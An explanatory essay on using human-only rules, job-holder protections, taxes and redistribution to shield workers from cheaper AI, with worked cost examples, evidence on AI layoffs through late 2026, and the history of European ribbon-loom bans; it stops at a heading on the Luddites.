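# Using law and taxation to protect people from AI competition, and when it works

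## What does it mean to enforce a human advantage over AI?

Enforcing a human advantage over AI means using law, contracts or taxes to keep people employed, in control or receiving an income when an AI system could do the same job for less. The tools come from ordinary licensing, employment, property and tax law, and governments tried some of them on earlier machines. American states began applying them to AI in 2025 and 2026. Economists disagree about how much protection people will need and whether any of it can last once AI can do nearly all work.

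Suppose a public school in California could buy an AI tutor that teaches algebra as well as its current teacher, for a tenth of the salary. The difference between those two prices, for work of the same standard, is the cost gap. Under a law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in June 2026, every public school employee and contractor must be a "natural person", that is, a human being (GovBuddy, *AB 2148*, 2026). From 1 January 2027 (EdSource, 2026), the school may not appoint the tutor to the teacher's post, though it can still buy the tutor. Legislative staff described the law as mainly a statement of intent that leaves schools free to use AI as a support tool (California Senate Committee on Education, *AB 2148*, 2026).

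The teacher competes with AI systems that do the job alone and with people or firms that use AI to outdo those who work without it, such as a colleague who handles three classes with AI help or a private school across town. The California law bars the AI system but not the colleague or the private school. In the California Assembly Committee on Education's *AB 2148* (2026), the California Federation of Teachers asserts that software has already replaced every teacher at two private schools in the state, called Alpha Schools. Private schools are outside competitors, meaning firms (or, in other cases, states) that the rule doesn't cover. If enough parents move their children to private schools, the public school teacher loses work even though nobody has broken the law.

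### Five means, and what each one protects

Governments have roughly five ways to intervene.

1. A human-only rule lets only people do a stated task or hold a stated job. It protects the task, whoever happens to perform it. California's school law is one. Another, in the package that the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) sets out, bars lawyers from handing core legal work, such as drafting briefs, entirely to AI.
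2. Job-holder protection shields the people now in a job and lets the job itself go later. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks* describes a New Jersey bill that would require 90 days' notice of AI layoffs, and a Minnesota bill that would keep affected staff on their wages for 90 days.
3. A status rule determines who may own property, hold office, sign contracts or count as an author. It protects a position of control, which need not be a job at all. The California package has a minor relative of this: comments at local government meetings must now come from real people.
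4. Taxes and subsidies leave the choice with the employer and change the cost gap. They protect a wage. A Mississippi bill would have taxed larger employers up to $10,000 for each position they displaced with AI; it stalled, as did a similar one in New York. The New Jersey bill works from the other side, with a tax credit of up to $750,000 for employers who deploy AI and keep their headcount.
5. Redistribution taxes some incomes or assets and passes the proceeds, or the assets themselves, to other people. It protects an income and makes no attempt to save the job. New Jersey's bill would add 26 weeks of unemployment benefit for people whom AI has displaced.

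One bill can use several of these at once. The harder disagreement is over what deserves protecting. Irwin and Brown (2026) reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, argued in November 2026 that governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments and spend revenue from AI on jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Someone who thinks people mainly need money will find this a roundabout way to provide it, while someone who thinks they need work and the bargaining power of a tight job market will object that cash provides neither.

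### Why AI's price can cap a person's pay

Whether a worker needs protection from AI depends on how it affects the value of their labour. AI is a substitute when it replaces human work and a complement when it makes that work more valuable. Translation software, for example, is a substitute for someone who translates routine manuals, but a complement to an exporter's sales staff, who can use it to sell in more languages.

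*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models both labour that AI can replace and labour that it complements. For replaceable labour, firms choose whichever is cheaper, people or AI. They hire people while AI is expensive. In the transition that follows, the wage exactly equals AI's price, because firms would switch to AI at any higher wage. After that, firms that make final goods use only AI, and the workers they no longer employ move into building it. In the model, AI's price does not cap the wages of people whose labour AI complements.

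Being a complement is no guarantee either. A worked example in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) has a large group of skilled workers and a small group of people who are poor at the tasks but good at coordinating others. As AI improves, the skilled workers drop out of employment and the coordinators move over to running teams of AI systems. The coordinators keep their jobs, and the wages of both groups fall anyway. A worker can also stop being a complement overnight. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), pay for any task whose output is easy to measure sinks towards the cost of the computing power that does it, while pay for hard-to-measure work rises, until somebody finds a way to measure that too. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can stand in for people across all work.)

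The standard reply to this is comparative advantage. Trade rewards people for doing what they are least bad at relative to their other options, so even someone who is worse at everything has something to sell. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) uses the textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary but still hires one, because typing would take time away from making deals.

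To illustrate the argument and its limits, suppose an AI system can review 100 contracts or write 20 letters in an hour, while a clerk can review one contract or write four letters. The AI is better at both tasks, but the firm has only one such system, and clients pay $10 for each review. Writing the clerk's four letters would take the AI 12 minutes, in which it could instead earn $200 by reviewing 20 contracts. The firm therefore gains by hiring the clerk at any wage below $200 an hour.

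Now let the firm rent as many copies of the AI as it likes for $20 an hour. The clerk's comparative advantage in letters is exactly what it was, because nobody's relative speeds have changed. But 12 minutes of AI time now cost $4, so $4 an hour is the most the firm will pay. If the rent drops to $1, the limit is 20 cents. In general, if a person produces $h$ units an hour, the AI produces $m$, and an hour of AI time costs $r$, the wage $w$ obeys

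$$w \le \frac{h}{m}\,r.$$

Comparative advantage describes who does what work, but the wage depends on $r$, which is high only while AI time is scarce. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) derives a similar result for a whole economy, in which wages converge to the value of the computing power needed to reproduce the person's work as computing power expands. Smith thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most people will have well-paid jobs even when AI is better at every task. By this arithmetic, that requires AI time to stay scarce relative to the uses people find for it.

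Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* models wages with the textbook production function $Y = AL^aK^b$, where $Y$ is output, $L$ labour, $K$ physical capital and $A$ the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output added by one more unit of labour, which is $aAL^{a-1}K^b$. If AI can do everything a worker does, deploying it has the same effect as raising $L$. With $a = 0.6$, raising $L$ tenfold while holding $A$ and $K$ fixed cuts the wage by about 60%.

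That result depends heavily on "no other change", as the essay concedes. AI would also help to build factories and speed up invention, which raises $K$ and $A$, so wages might well rise for years. The essay is pessimistic about the long run, when invention slows down and land and energy remain scarce. In a purely human economy, starvation sets a floor on wages, because if pay falls below subsistence, the workforce shrinks until pay recovers. With AI doing the work, the floor is the cost of the energy that runs the AI, which may be far less than the cost of feeding a person. The essay offers personal guesses of a one in three chance that wages fall below subsistence within 20 years and a two in three chance within a century, but the argument about the floor doesn't depend on them.

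Low wages need not mean poverty, since people can also live on dividends, benefits or gifts, so the labour share, the part of national income paid for human work, should be tracked separately from wages. Suppose national income grows from 100 to 1,000 while total pay grows from 60 to 90. Total pay has risen by half, but the labour share has fallen from 60% to 9%. In Restrepo's model, the labour share approaches zero, although average wages can end up higher than before AGI (Fortune, 2026).

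### Four tests of success

A rule that protects people can "work" in several different senses, and the school example shows the differences.

The first question is whether people obey the rule, which here means whether the district appoints a human being. The second is whether people still do the work. The district could satisfy the law by having one adult sit at the back of the room while software teaches sixty pupils. The third is whether workers keep their incomes, since the district might pay that adult as a supervisor and not as a teacher. The fourth is whether they keep real control. If the AI grades the essays and the teacher signs whatever comes out, the result is nominal review, meaning human approval that meets the letter of a rule but changes nothing.

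A measure can pass one of these tests and fail the other three. Generous redistribution keeps incomes up even if people do none of the work. A ban on AI-owned companies might keep control with humans, but only a few dozen of them, while everyone else's pay collapses.

Cost and duration also matter. Taxpayers, customers or pupils pay for the cost gap, which changes as AI gets cheaper. Keeping the clerk on $25 an hour cost the firm nothing when its only AI system was needed for more valuable work. Once AI time rents for $20 an hour, keeping the clerk costs $21 an hour more than having AI do the same work. A rule can therefore look successful for years simply because it hasn't yet been needed.

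### How much replacement had happened by late 2026

Less than the headlines suggested, on most measures, though perhaps a good deal for people at the start of their careers.

The commonly quoted count of job cuts attributed to AI comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off staff find new jobs and tracks the cuts American employers announce. Employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI between January and November 2026, up from 54,694 in the same months of 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026). AI's share of all announced cuts rose from under 5% to 21%, partly because the total fell. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) put all cuts for the period at 692,510, down 41% from a year earlier, with government cuts down 92%.

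Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that these figures record the reasons employers chose to give, and nobody checks them. Blaming AI is more flattering to an employer than admitting it hired too many people in 2021. Since 2025, New York has asked employers to disclose on their official layoff notices whether AI played a part. Giella reported that no notice cited AI in the first year. Either AI caused very few layoffs in New York or employers blame AI when talking to investors but not when reporting to the state, and we can't tell which from the notices.

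The scale of AI layoffs is modest in any case. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that American employers laid off about 1.6 million people in September 2026, which was a low month by historical standards. Eleven months of announced cuts blamed on AI total less than a tenth of that number. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report* (2026). *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compares occupations by their exposure to AI and finds that unemployment since 2022 had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. If AI were replacing workers on a mass scale, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed occupations.

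Goldman Sachs economists expect the damage later, Lichtenberg reports. They forecast one more year of little hiring and little firing before displacement grows, and one of them estimates that up to 9% of workers could lose their jobs in the transition. They have some reason to expect a delay, because during past automation the share of Americans in routine jobs fell during recessions rather than steadily, and did not recover afterwards.

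The best evidence that AI has already affected employment concerns young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records to follow workers aged 22 to 25. Their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones, up from a 15% gap a year earlier. The losses were in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they use it as a complement. The researchers don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It shrinks once they account for education, and some of the divergence began before generative AI was in wide use.

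Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for a rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 and found nothing unusual. The two results can both be true, because a graduate who wanted to write software but took a warehouse job is missing from the payroll count of exposed occupations and is not counted as unemployed.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, with little sign of extra departures. Irwin and Brown report the same pattern in a separate estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implied, though higher interest rates and the end of a hiring boom may explain part of that shortfall. The notice periods and guaranteed wages in the New Jersey and Minnesota bills cover people who already have a job, so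 they don't help young people whom no employer has hired.

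## What does it cost to keep people in work that AI does for less?

A human-only rule can benefit young people who have not yet been hired, because it keeps the work open to them. But for as long as the rule lasts, someone has to pay the extra cost of using a person instead of AI for every hour of that work.

Suppose human tutors in a town charge $60 an hour, and an AI tutor gives equally good lessons for $10. Families buy more lessons when lessons are cheaper.

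Let $P$ be the price of an hour in dollars and $Q$ the number of hours, in thousands, that families buy in a year. Then

$$Q = 120 - P.$$

Families buy 110 thousand hours of tutoring at $10 an hour if the town allows AI tutors, but only 60 thousand hours at $60 an hour if only people may teach.

The rule costs families $4.25 million a year. They pay $50 extra for each of the 60 thousand hours of lessons they still buy, which comes to $3 million. They also go without 50 thousand hours that they would have bought at $10. Those hours were worth between $10 and $60 each to them, or $35 on average, so families lose an average of $25 on each hour they give up, which adds $1.25 million.

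### How much of that is waste

The $3 million goes to the tutors. Whether society as a whole loses any of it depends on what the tutors would do without the rule.

Suppose the best other use of their time, free time included, is worth $10 an hour. An hour of human tutoring then uses up $10 worth of somebody's time, and an hour of AI tutoring uses up $10 worth of chips and electricity. Society gives up the same amount either way, so the $3 million is a pure transfer from families to tutors. (If the tutors' time were worth less than $10, they could undercut the AI and wouldn't need the rule.)

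If the tutors could produce work worth $40 an hour in another job, the rule wastes $30 an hour by keeping them in a task that AI does for $10. Over 60,000 hours, that comes to $1.8 million. The tutors are only $20 an hour better off than they would be in the other job, so they gain $1.2 million of the extra $3 million that families pay.

| Value of a tutor's hour elsewhere | Tutors gain | Labour wasted | Value of lessons lost | Net loss to society |
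|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $3.0m | $0 | $1.25m | $1.25m |
| $40 | $1.2m | $1.8m | $1.25m | $3.05m |
| $60 | $0 | $3.0m | $1.25m | $4.25m |

Families lose $4.25 million in every row. What changes is how much of it reaches anybody.

The usual economic objection to protecting jobs assumes that workers have better jobs to move to, roughly as in the second or third row. Advising tutors to retrain as bookkeepers, for example, is reasonable only until AI does the bookkeeping. If AI takes over the other jobs too, the town's situation moves closer to the first row, and protection wastes less labour.

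Even when a worker has no other job available, their time has value because they could spend it on leisure. *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (Korinek and Juelfs, 2022) models a person who has some income that doesn't come from work and decides whether a job is worth the hours. The more of this income the person has, the less an extra dollar matters to them, and the higher the wage must be before they take the job. If AI makes society rich and people share in the wealth, a tutor with no other job available could still value an hour at $40 because they would rather spend it at the beach.

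### When AI gets cheaper still

If the AI tutor's cost falls from $10 to $1, the rule costs families $5.28 million: $3.54 million in higher payments and $1.74 million in lessons they don't buy. That is about a quarter more than before, although AI has become ten times cheaper. Even if AI tutoring became free, the rule's cost would rise only to $5.4 million.

As AI gets cheaper, the tax needed to bring it up to the human price of $60 rises sharply as a percentage but only slightly in dollars. When AI costs $10, the town needs a tax of $50, or 500%. When AI costs $1, the town needs a tax of $59, or 5,900%. The saving from evading the tax also rises by only $9, but the council may still be reluctant to vote for a 5,900% tax.

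The cost of the rule has an upper limit here because families would take only 120,000 hours of lessons even if lessons were free. Total spending on AI tutoring falls from $1.1 million at $10 an hour to $119,000 at $1 an hour, so any further price cut could save little more.

For many services, the amount people buy depends on the price. Suppose families always spend $3.6 million a year on tutoring, however many hours that buys. At the human price, they still buy 60,000 hours.

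But when AI costs $c$ dollars an hour, the rule now costs them, in thousands of dollars,

$$3600 \,\ln\!\left(\frac{60}{c}\right).$$

That is about $6.5 million when AI costs $10 an hour and $14.7 million when it costs $1. Each further tenfold fall in the price of AI adds another $8.3 million, with no upper limit, because families keep finding uses for the extra hours.

There is probably a limit to how much tutoring people will use, since a child has only so many hours in the day, but there may be no such limit for software or medical research. For a whole economy, *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* gives a rule for estimating the gains: a 1% improvement in AI's productivity raises output by 1% times AI's share of spending, or 0.2% if that share is a fifth. In the paper's model, the share starts at zero and grows as AI replaces people, reaching a third in its illustration. Each improvement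 therefore adds more than the last, and a country that bans AI from most work gives up more as AI improves. The loss from a rule that covers one occupation is much less likely to keep growing in this way.

The ceiling also assumes that AI does the work no better than a person. Suppose families come to value an AI lesson at $30 more than a human one, perhaps because it is available at midnight and in Tagalog. At $10 an hour they would buy 140,000 hours, and the rule would cost them $8 million a year instead of $4.25 million. Korinek and Juelfs mention harder cases, such as driverless cars, which may kill far fewer people than human drivers, and a well-calibrated AI judge, which may be more accurate and more humane than a human one. A human-only rule in those jobs could lead to avoidable deaths or needless years in prison.

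### What licensing has cost

California's school law takes effect in January 2027, so nobody can measure its cost yet. Occupational licensing, which allows only people with specified training to do a job, is a closely related policy with good data. About one in five employed Americans of working age holds a licence.

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2022) uses differences between states in which jobs require a licence. For example, Minnesota licenses dental assistants but Wisconsin doesn't, and Texas licenses opticians but Louisiana doesn't. Using a national survey that has asked about licences since 2015, the paper compares each occupation in a state with the same occupation in other states and with other occupations in the same state. This removes the effects of anything that makes opticians generally well paid or Texas generally cheap.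 The remaining difference is the effect of licensing, provided that states' licensing choices aren't related to something else about those particular jobs.

Moving an occupation from fully unlicensed to fully licensed raised hourly wages by 15% and weekly hours by 3%, but cut employment by 29%. The wage estimate is fairly reliable, staying between 12% and 17% when the researchers changed the comparison. The drop in employment is less certain, ranging from 8% to 32%. The 8% estimate, which comes from comparing similar occupations within one state, is statistically hard to distinguish from zero. Some workers also misreport whether they hold a licence, which probably inflates all these estimates somewhat.

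In a model where a fall in employment indicates that workers find the occupation less attractive, the welfare loss from licensing was about 12% of everything that workers and customers together gain from the occupation. Workers bore roughly 70% of the loss, even though licensing raises wages, because the required training delays entry into the job by about a year and the higher wage repaid only about 60% of what the training cost.

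A human-only rule requires no training, so it avoids that part of the loss. Unlike a licence, it also excludes machines rather than people, so human employment in the job should be higher with the rule than without it. But the two often apply to the same job. California's rules for teachers and lawyers, for example, cover jobs that already require a licence. Licensing excludes young people most, and it cut the number of workers aged 25 or under by 48%. If a new licensing law exempts people already in the job, only later entrants have to train, which may be why established workers so often support such laws.

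Customers paid more, but they also valued what they bought more highly, which offset about 80% of the price rise. All these results come from occupations that only some states license. For jobs that every state licenses, such as medicine and law, Kleiner and Soltas extrapolate that a licence raises what customers are willing to pay by around 50%, enough to make licensing worthwhile. Protection can therefore leave buyers little or no worse off if they believe they are getting something for it.

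### Will buyers pay extra for a person?

Suppose the families in the town value an hour with the AI tutor at $20 less than an hour with a human one. The human-only rule then costs them $2.25 million a year instead of $4.25 million, and the tax needed to make them indifferent between the two tutors falls from $50 to $30. If the difference in value were more than $50, human tutors would keep the work without a law.

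Korinek and Juelfs call jobs that survive in this way "nostalgic", and suggest priests, judges and lawmakers as candidates. They set three conditions: buyers must be able to tell a person from a machine, must still prefer the person when the machine's record is as good or better, and must have enough income to pay for human services. The third is far from certain in an economy where wages have collapsed. A labelling law could meet the first condition far more cheaply than a ban, but it can't meet the other two.

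*What will be scarce?*, by the economist Alex Imas, makes the optimistic case that as people get richer, they spend more of their money on things whose value depends on who provides them, such as teaching, nursing, restaurants and art. Farm work shrank from about 40% of American jobs in 1900 to under 2% today, and by one estimate Imas cites, rising incomes explain over three quarters of such shifts between sectors. Starbucks could have automated most of its coffee-making years ago. It tried running its shops with fewer staff, but decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

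Imas also has evidence from an experiment in which people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value they put on a human-made print by 44%, compared with 21% for an AI-made one. This premium for owning something nobody else can have probably matters more for paintings and tailored suits than for home care. Imas concedes that labour's share of national income may still fall, and thinks the argument fits rich countries best.

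Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) ran a more direct test in *Creative destruction*, with less encouraging results. They paid people to design small computer games with the help of an AI coding agent, starting from a plain game similar to Tetris. A second AI system designed games on its own using the same coding agent. It worked from one fixed prompt and could not test the result. Buyers then stated the most they would pay, in real money, to play the new game instead of the plain one for about a minute.

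Buyers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the amateurs'. Games by professionals from creative industries drew higher offers than the amateurs' but lower offers than the AI's. Across all the experiments, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer didn't help either.

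The games took minutes to make, and the designers were strangers. The "human" games also contained a lot of AI work, which may have weakened the label's appeal. The result is bad news for people who do anonymous, mid-level creative work, but it is much weaker evidence about a nurse or teacher whom the customer meets every day.

For personal services, the evidence is thinner. When *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people what they would pay each month for AI help, the median was $8.99 for support at work and $2 for mental health and emotional support. That fits a preference for human comfort, but people might not want to pay much for comfort from anyone. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) also found that AI support shifts people's preferences even when they didn't choose it.

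Survey answers suggest that some resistance to automation would fade as AI improved, but most of it would remain. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 Americans about 940 occupations. Respondents accepted automation in about 30% of the occupations with AI as it is now, and in 58% if it were better and cheaper than a person, according to *Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?* from Poznań University of Economics and Business. In the remaining two fifths or so, they said they would object even to a better and cheaper machine. The study's abstract, which appears in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), distinguishes objections to AI's performance, which fade as it improves, from objections of principle, which don't. But the survey respondents weren't spending money, and Conlon and Schwardmann's buyers, who were, showed no such loyalty.

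Some buyers even pay more for a service without a human worker. Obi, which compares ride prices, found a median fare of $17.25 for Waymo's driverless cars between late November 2025 and 1 January 2026, against $14.94 for Uber and $12.99 for Lyft. In an earlier Obi survey, 70% of people who had tried Waymo preferred it to Uber and Lyft, according to In Business Phoenix's *First In-Depth Analysis of Waymo’s Entry into the Rideshare Market Released*. Riders may be paying for a newer car or the novelty, but some evidently prefer to ride without a driver. A law protecting drivers would have to overcome that preference as well as any cost gap.

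### When work is worth supporting anyway

Some work may be worth keeping even though AI does it for less and no buyer will pay extra. Korinek and Juelfs first consider a society that aims for the greatest total well-being and can share out income however it likes. As machines produce more, that society should release people from work, starting with those who produce least and enjoy their jobs least. The economy loses little when these people stop working, and they value their free time as much as anyone does. Welfare systems that make low-paid people work in return for benefits do roughly the opposite.

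Whether a person should keep a job that AI could do for less can depend on how much they enjoy it. If they would willingly give it up for less than their wage, and AI is cheap enough, their employer could automate the job, compensate them and still have money left over. Korinek and Juelfs suspect that this is true of most people, because Gallup found that nearly 85% of employees worldwide are not engaged in their work. That is weak evidence, since a bored employee may still value the routine and the colleagues. Someone who would need more than their wage to give up the job should keep it, in the extreme case even if the work produces nothing of value.

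The game designers seem to have been close to that extreme. About 92% would have paid to do the task rather than skip it, and the average offer was 41 cents. The offers also reflect the payment they expected for their games, so they don't measure enjoyment alone, but the average was at least as much as the games earned. However, designers who had watched the AI make a game took slightly less pride in their own next one. Tutors in protected jobs would also know that a machine could replace them, which a law can do little to change.

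People who love their work don't need a subsidy to do it, provided they have something else to live on. Korinek and Juelfs see a case for public support only when work benefits other people, through social ties or political stability, or benefits the worker in ways the worker overlooks. Their example of the second is someone who is lonely and idle and would be happier with a schedule and some company. Work can also do harm in both ways. Commuters add to traffic, and some people who think they live for their work would be happier at home.

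In simplified notation, the right subsidy for an hour of work is

$$s = \frac{E + (B - \hat{B})}{m},$$

where $E$ is the benefit to other people, $B$ is the benefit the worker really gets from the work apart from pay, $\hat{B}$ is the benefit the worker expects, and $m$ is how much an extra dollar matters to the worker. If the top line is negative, the subsidy becomes a tax. As people get richer $m$ shrinks, so the same social benefit justifies a larger subsidy in dollars.

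For the tutors, these extra benefits have to be large enough to outweigh the town's net loss. Spread over 60 thousand hours, that loss is about $21 an hour if the tutors' time is otherwise worth $10, and about $51 if they could be producing $40 elsewhere. The $51 is especially hard to make up, because the other job would also provide company and a schedule. Even where the benefits are large enough, Korinek and Juelfs propose a subsidy, which doesn't force families to pay the price of a human tutor.

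If the only aim is to protect the tutors' income, giving them cash costs less than the rule. In the first row of the table, the rule costs families $4.25 million and makes the tutors $3 million better off. A cheque for $3 million would help the tutors just as much and leave families $1.25 million better off. In the second row, a cheque for $1.2 million is enough, and families save $3.05 million.

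Taxes also cause some waste, because they discourage whatever the government taxes. The rule beats the cheque only if raising each dollar wastes more than 42 cents in the first row, or more than $2.50 in the second. The cheque is therefore much better while workers have other options, but its advantage shrinks once they don't. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, taxing the workers whose wages AI raises can leave every group better off without limiting the use of AI.

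Korinek and Juelfs favor eventually paying everyone a basic income with no work requirement. They add that such payments raise wages for those who keep working, because fewer people compete for each job. That effect disappears where the price of AI caps wages, because an employer short of workers can rent more AI.

Cash doesn't replace what a job gives people besides money. Korinek and Juelfs cite research linking job loss to worse mental and physical health, disrupted families and children who do less well at school. But they also cite evidence that retirement, on average, makes people happier. Retired people have a respectable reason not to work, and customs that go with it. Korinek and Juelfs infer that society could build similar customs for people of working age, though it may take a generation, and that governments may want to support jobs in the meantime for those who want them.

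## What happened when governments banned or restricted labour-saving machines?

The calculations for the town's tutors depend on the council being able to enforce its rule. Governments have been trying to protect workers from machines for at least four centuries, and most found the laws harder to enforce than to pass.

### The ribbon loom

An ordinary loom made one ribbon at a time, but the ribbon loom, which probably dates from the late sixteenth century, could make sixteen or more at once. On some versions, a boy who had never learned to weave could keep every shuttle moving. The machine threatened both weavers' jobs and the value of their training.

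The best-known story about the ribbon loom is probably a legend. In a book published in Venice in 1636, Secondo Lancellotti reported that a man called Anthony Moller had seen one in Danzig about fifty years earlier. The city council supposedly feared that the loom would turn weavers into beggars, so it suppressed the machine and had the inventor secretly strangled or drowned. Karl Marx repeated the story in *Capital*. Danzig may well have had a ribbon loom, but one second-hand recollection is weak evidence of a secret killing.

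The Dutch evidence is stronger. Weavers in Leiden rioted against the loom in about 1621, and the magistrates banned it. On 11 August 1623 the States-General, the Dutch Republic's central assembly, restricted it throughout the country because, it said, the loom had ruined many thousands of people who wove ribbons on ordinary looms. The assembly renewed the restriction in 1639 and 1648, then relaxed it somewhat in 1661.

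Elsewhere the main beneficiaries of such bans were guild masters. A guild was an association of people in one trade that held a legal monopoly on that trade in its town. According to *The Economics of Guilds* (Ogilvie 2014), masters made up at most 5% of the inhabitants of Paris, and most guilds shut out women, Jews and migrants. Courts enforced guild rules against members, outsiders and even customers. In 1669 a town court fined a weaver a maidservant's yearly wage for letting a female servant weave. In 1662 a court in Bohemia fined three villagers for buying cheap clothes from tailors outside the guild. People still broke the rules, but Ogilvie notes that the monopolies had real effects anyway, because illegal producers faced higher costs and risked punishment.

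Courts could do much less about ribbons from abroad. When the Spanish Netherlands banned the loom in December 1664, the government complained that traders were smuggling in large quantities of goods made on it from Vianen and Culemborg, two small self-governing territories to the north. The Holy Roman Empire, a loose union of mostly German states, tried a wider ban, which the Emperor issued in 1685 after lobbying by the councils of Augsburg and Cologne. Hamburg's council reportedly burned a loom in public.

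Basel, a Swiss city on the Empire's edge, allowed the ribbon loom. According to Burghartz's *Aufbruch in den Kapitalismus*, the merchant Emanuel Hoffmann smuggled one out of Haarlem in 1667, although the Dutch strictly forbade its export. Basel's guild weavers objected, but the merchants who wanted to use the loom offered the city council a new tax on exported ribbons, and the council sided with them. Basel had 22 of the looms in 1670, 222 in 1690 and 2,206 in 1786.

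Basel became the Empire's leading ribbon supplier in the 1680s, even though the Emperor's ban on selling ribbons from such looms should have shut the city out of its main market. The worst scare came in 1719, when the trimming-makers of Augsburg persuaded the Emperor to renew the ban, and Basel's merchants warned that several thousand people would starve. The city's diplomats achieved little at the imperial court in Vienna, but they then reached a fairly cheap settlement in Frankfurt, which kept the trade fair there open to Basel's ribbons.

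The German states eventually gave up their bans on the ribbon loom. In an edict of July 1749, Prussia allowed guild masters to install the machines, because ordinary looms were too slow and needed too many workers to compete with the cheap Swiss and Dutch ribbons that merchants were importing. The edict also forbade guilds to treat journeymen (trained workers employed by a master) as dishonoured for working on the machines. Saxony lifted its 1720 ban in 1765, noting that other German states had already lifted theirs, and offered weavers 50 rix-dollars for each new loom that could make at least twelve silk ribbons at once.

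### Does competition between towns end resistance?

Desmet, Greif and Parente (2018), in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions*, offer a general theory of why such resistance ends. They model two towns whose craftsmen can organise to block a machine that unskilled people can operate. In simplified notation, let $F$ be the fixed cost of introducing the machine, $L$ the income that the craftsmen would lose, and $G$ the extra profit that the town's producers would earn before paying for either. Producers want the machine once

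$$G > F,$$

but they can overcome the craftsmen only once

$$G \ge F + L.$$

Between those two points the craftsmen form a guild and the machine stays out.

The producers reach the second point by taking customers from other towns. In the model, families spend the same amount on a product however producers make it. If Basel had sold ribbons only to its own citizens, cheaper weaving would not have raised the ribbon trade's revenue. The trade as a whole could then never have afforded to buy out the weavers, however large the city grew. Sales in Frankfurt brought in new money by taking business from weavers in places like Augsburg.

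The craftsmen need not receive any of that money. In the model, producers compensate them, but Desmet and colleagues mean this payment to stand for other ways of breaking resistance too, such as hiring guards or lobbying the government to send troops. In Basel, the merchants offered their tax to the council, not the weavers.

The theory explains well why the loom bans ended, but less well why they began. Prussia and Saxony gave up their bans because producers elsewhere were taking their customers. But the Emperor issued the ban of 1685 and renewed it in 1719 because competition from Basel was already strong. The Dutch were among the first to restrict the loom, even though theirs was one of the most commercial societies in Europe. Leiden's magistrates banned it although, as Ogilvie notes, the city had abolished its craft guilds, so angry weavers evidently didn't need a guild to get a machine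 banned.

Ogilvie gives a more political explanation. Guilds shared their monopoly profits with rulers, who enforced the monopoly in return. When industry moved to the countryside, town guilds outside England and the Low Countries mostly sought and got government protection from rural producers instead of loosening their own rules to compete. On this account, more competition can lead to more protection as long as rulers can keep the competitor out and see a benefit in doing so. Basel's merchants won by offering their rulers a better deal than the weavers could.

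The two explanations are fairly compatible. Competition from Basel made the bans expensive, but governments kept them until they decided that having a ribbon industry mattered more than protecting the old one, a decision that took 45 years in Saxony.

The statistical evidence is inconclusive. *Resistance to Technology Adoption* (Desmet and Parente, 2013) presents an earlier version of the theory, based on market size rather than rivalry between towns. It predicts that guilds will be absent from small markets, where nobody can afford the machine, and from large ones, where producers are rich enough to defeat the workers. The test used records of 1,385 guilds in 55 Italian cities from the fourteenth to the nineteenth century. Until about 1750, cities with guilds had around 35,000 people on average, compared with around 10,000 in cities without them. Guilds later disappeared from cities whose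 populations averaged about 45,000.

That matches the prediction, but the pattern is weaker in comparisons within a single Italian state or of one city over time. The data also show only whether a guild existed, not whether it blocked a machine. Authorities abolished 90% of the guilds for which the records give a reason for disappearance. Desmet and Parente reply that governments could not have abolished guilds that were still strong. In *Craft Guilds and Technological Change*, a study of the ribbon loom, Pfister (2008) argues that governments in most of continental Europe abolished guilds for political rather than industrial reasons. France, for example, abolished its guilds in 1791 and then imposed the reform on countries that its armies occupied.

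Pfister also thinks historians overgeneralise about guild hostility to machines. Evidence from the Italian ribbon trade supports him. *Between Innovation and Resistance* (Caracausi, 2024) finds that whether ribbon guilds accepted innovation depended on their particular privileges, and that sharing profits among members was vital to their acceptance.

Protection also lasted for Basel's silk dyers, whose guild rules dated from 1655. They fought off repeated attempts by ribbon merchants to do their own dyeing, and in 1745 the council banned the merchants from dyeing altogether. By the end of the century the council had allowed each master dyer far more workers and given the merchants a say in prices, and Burghartz knows of no further complaints. The dyers kept their monopoly by making it tolerable to the exporting merchants, who could also send yarn to Zurich or Bern if necessary.

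The loom made Basel rich, but most of the gain went to the merchants and large traders. By the end of the eighteenth century, thousands of people in the countryside were weaving at home for about twenty merchant houses. Many townspeople could buy little or no more than before. Basel had welcomed a smuggled loom, but it forbade its rural subjects to take looms abroad and punished workers who left for foreign employers.

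### English cloth workers and the Luddites

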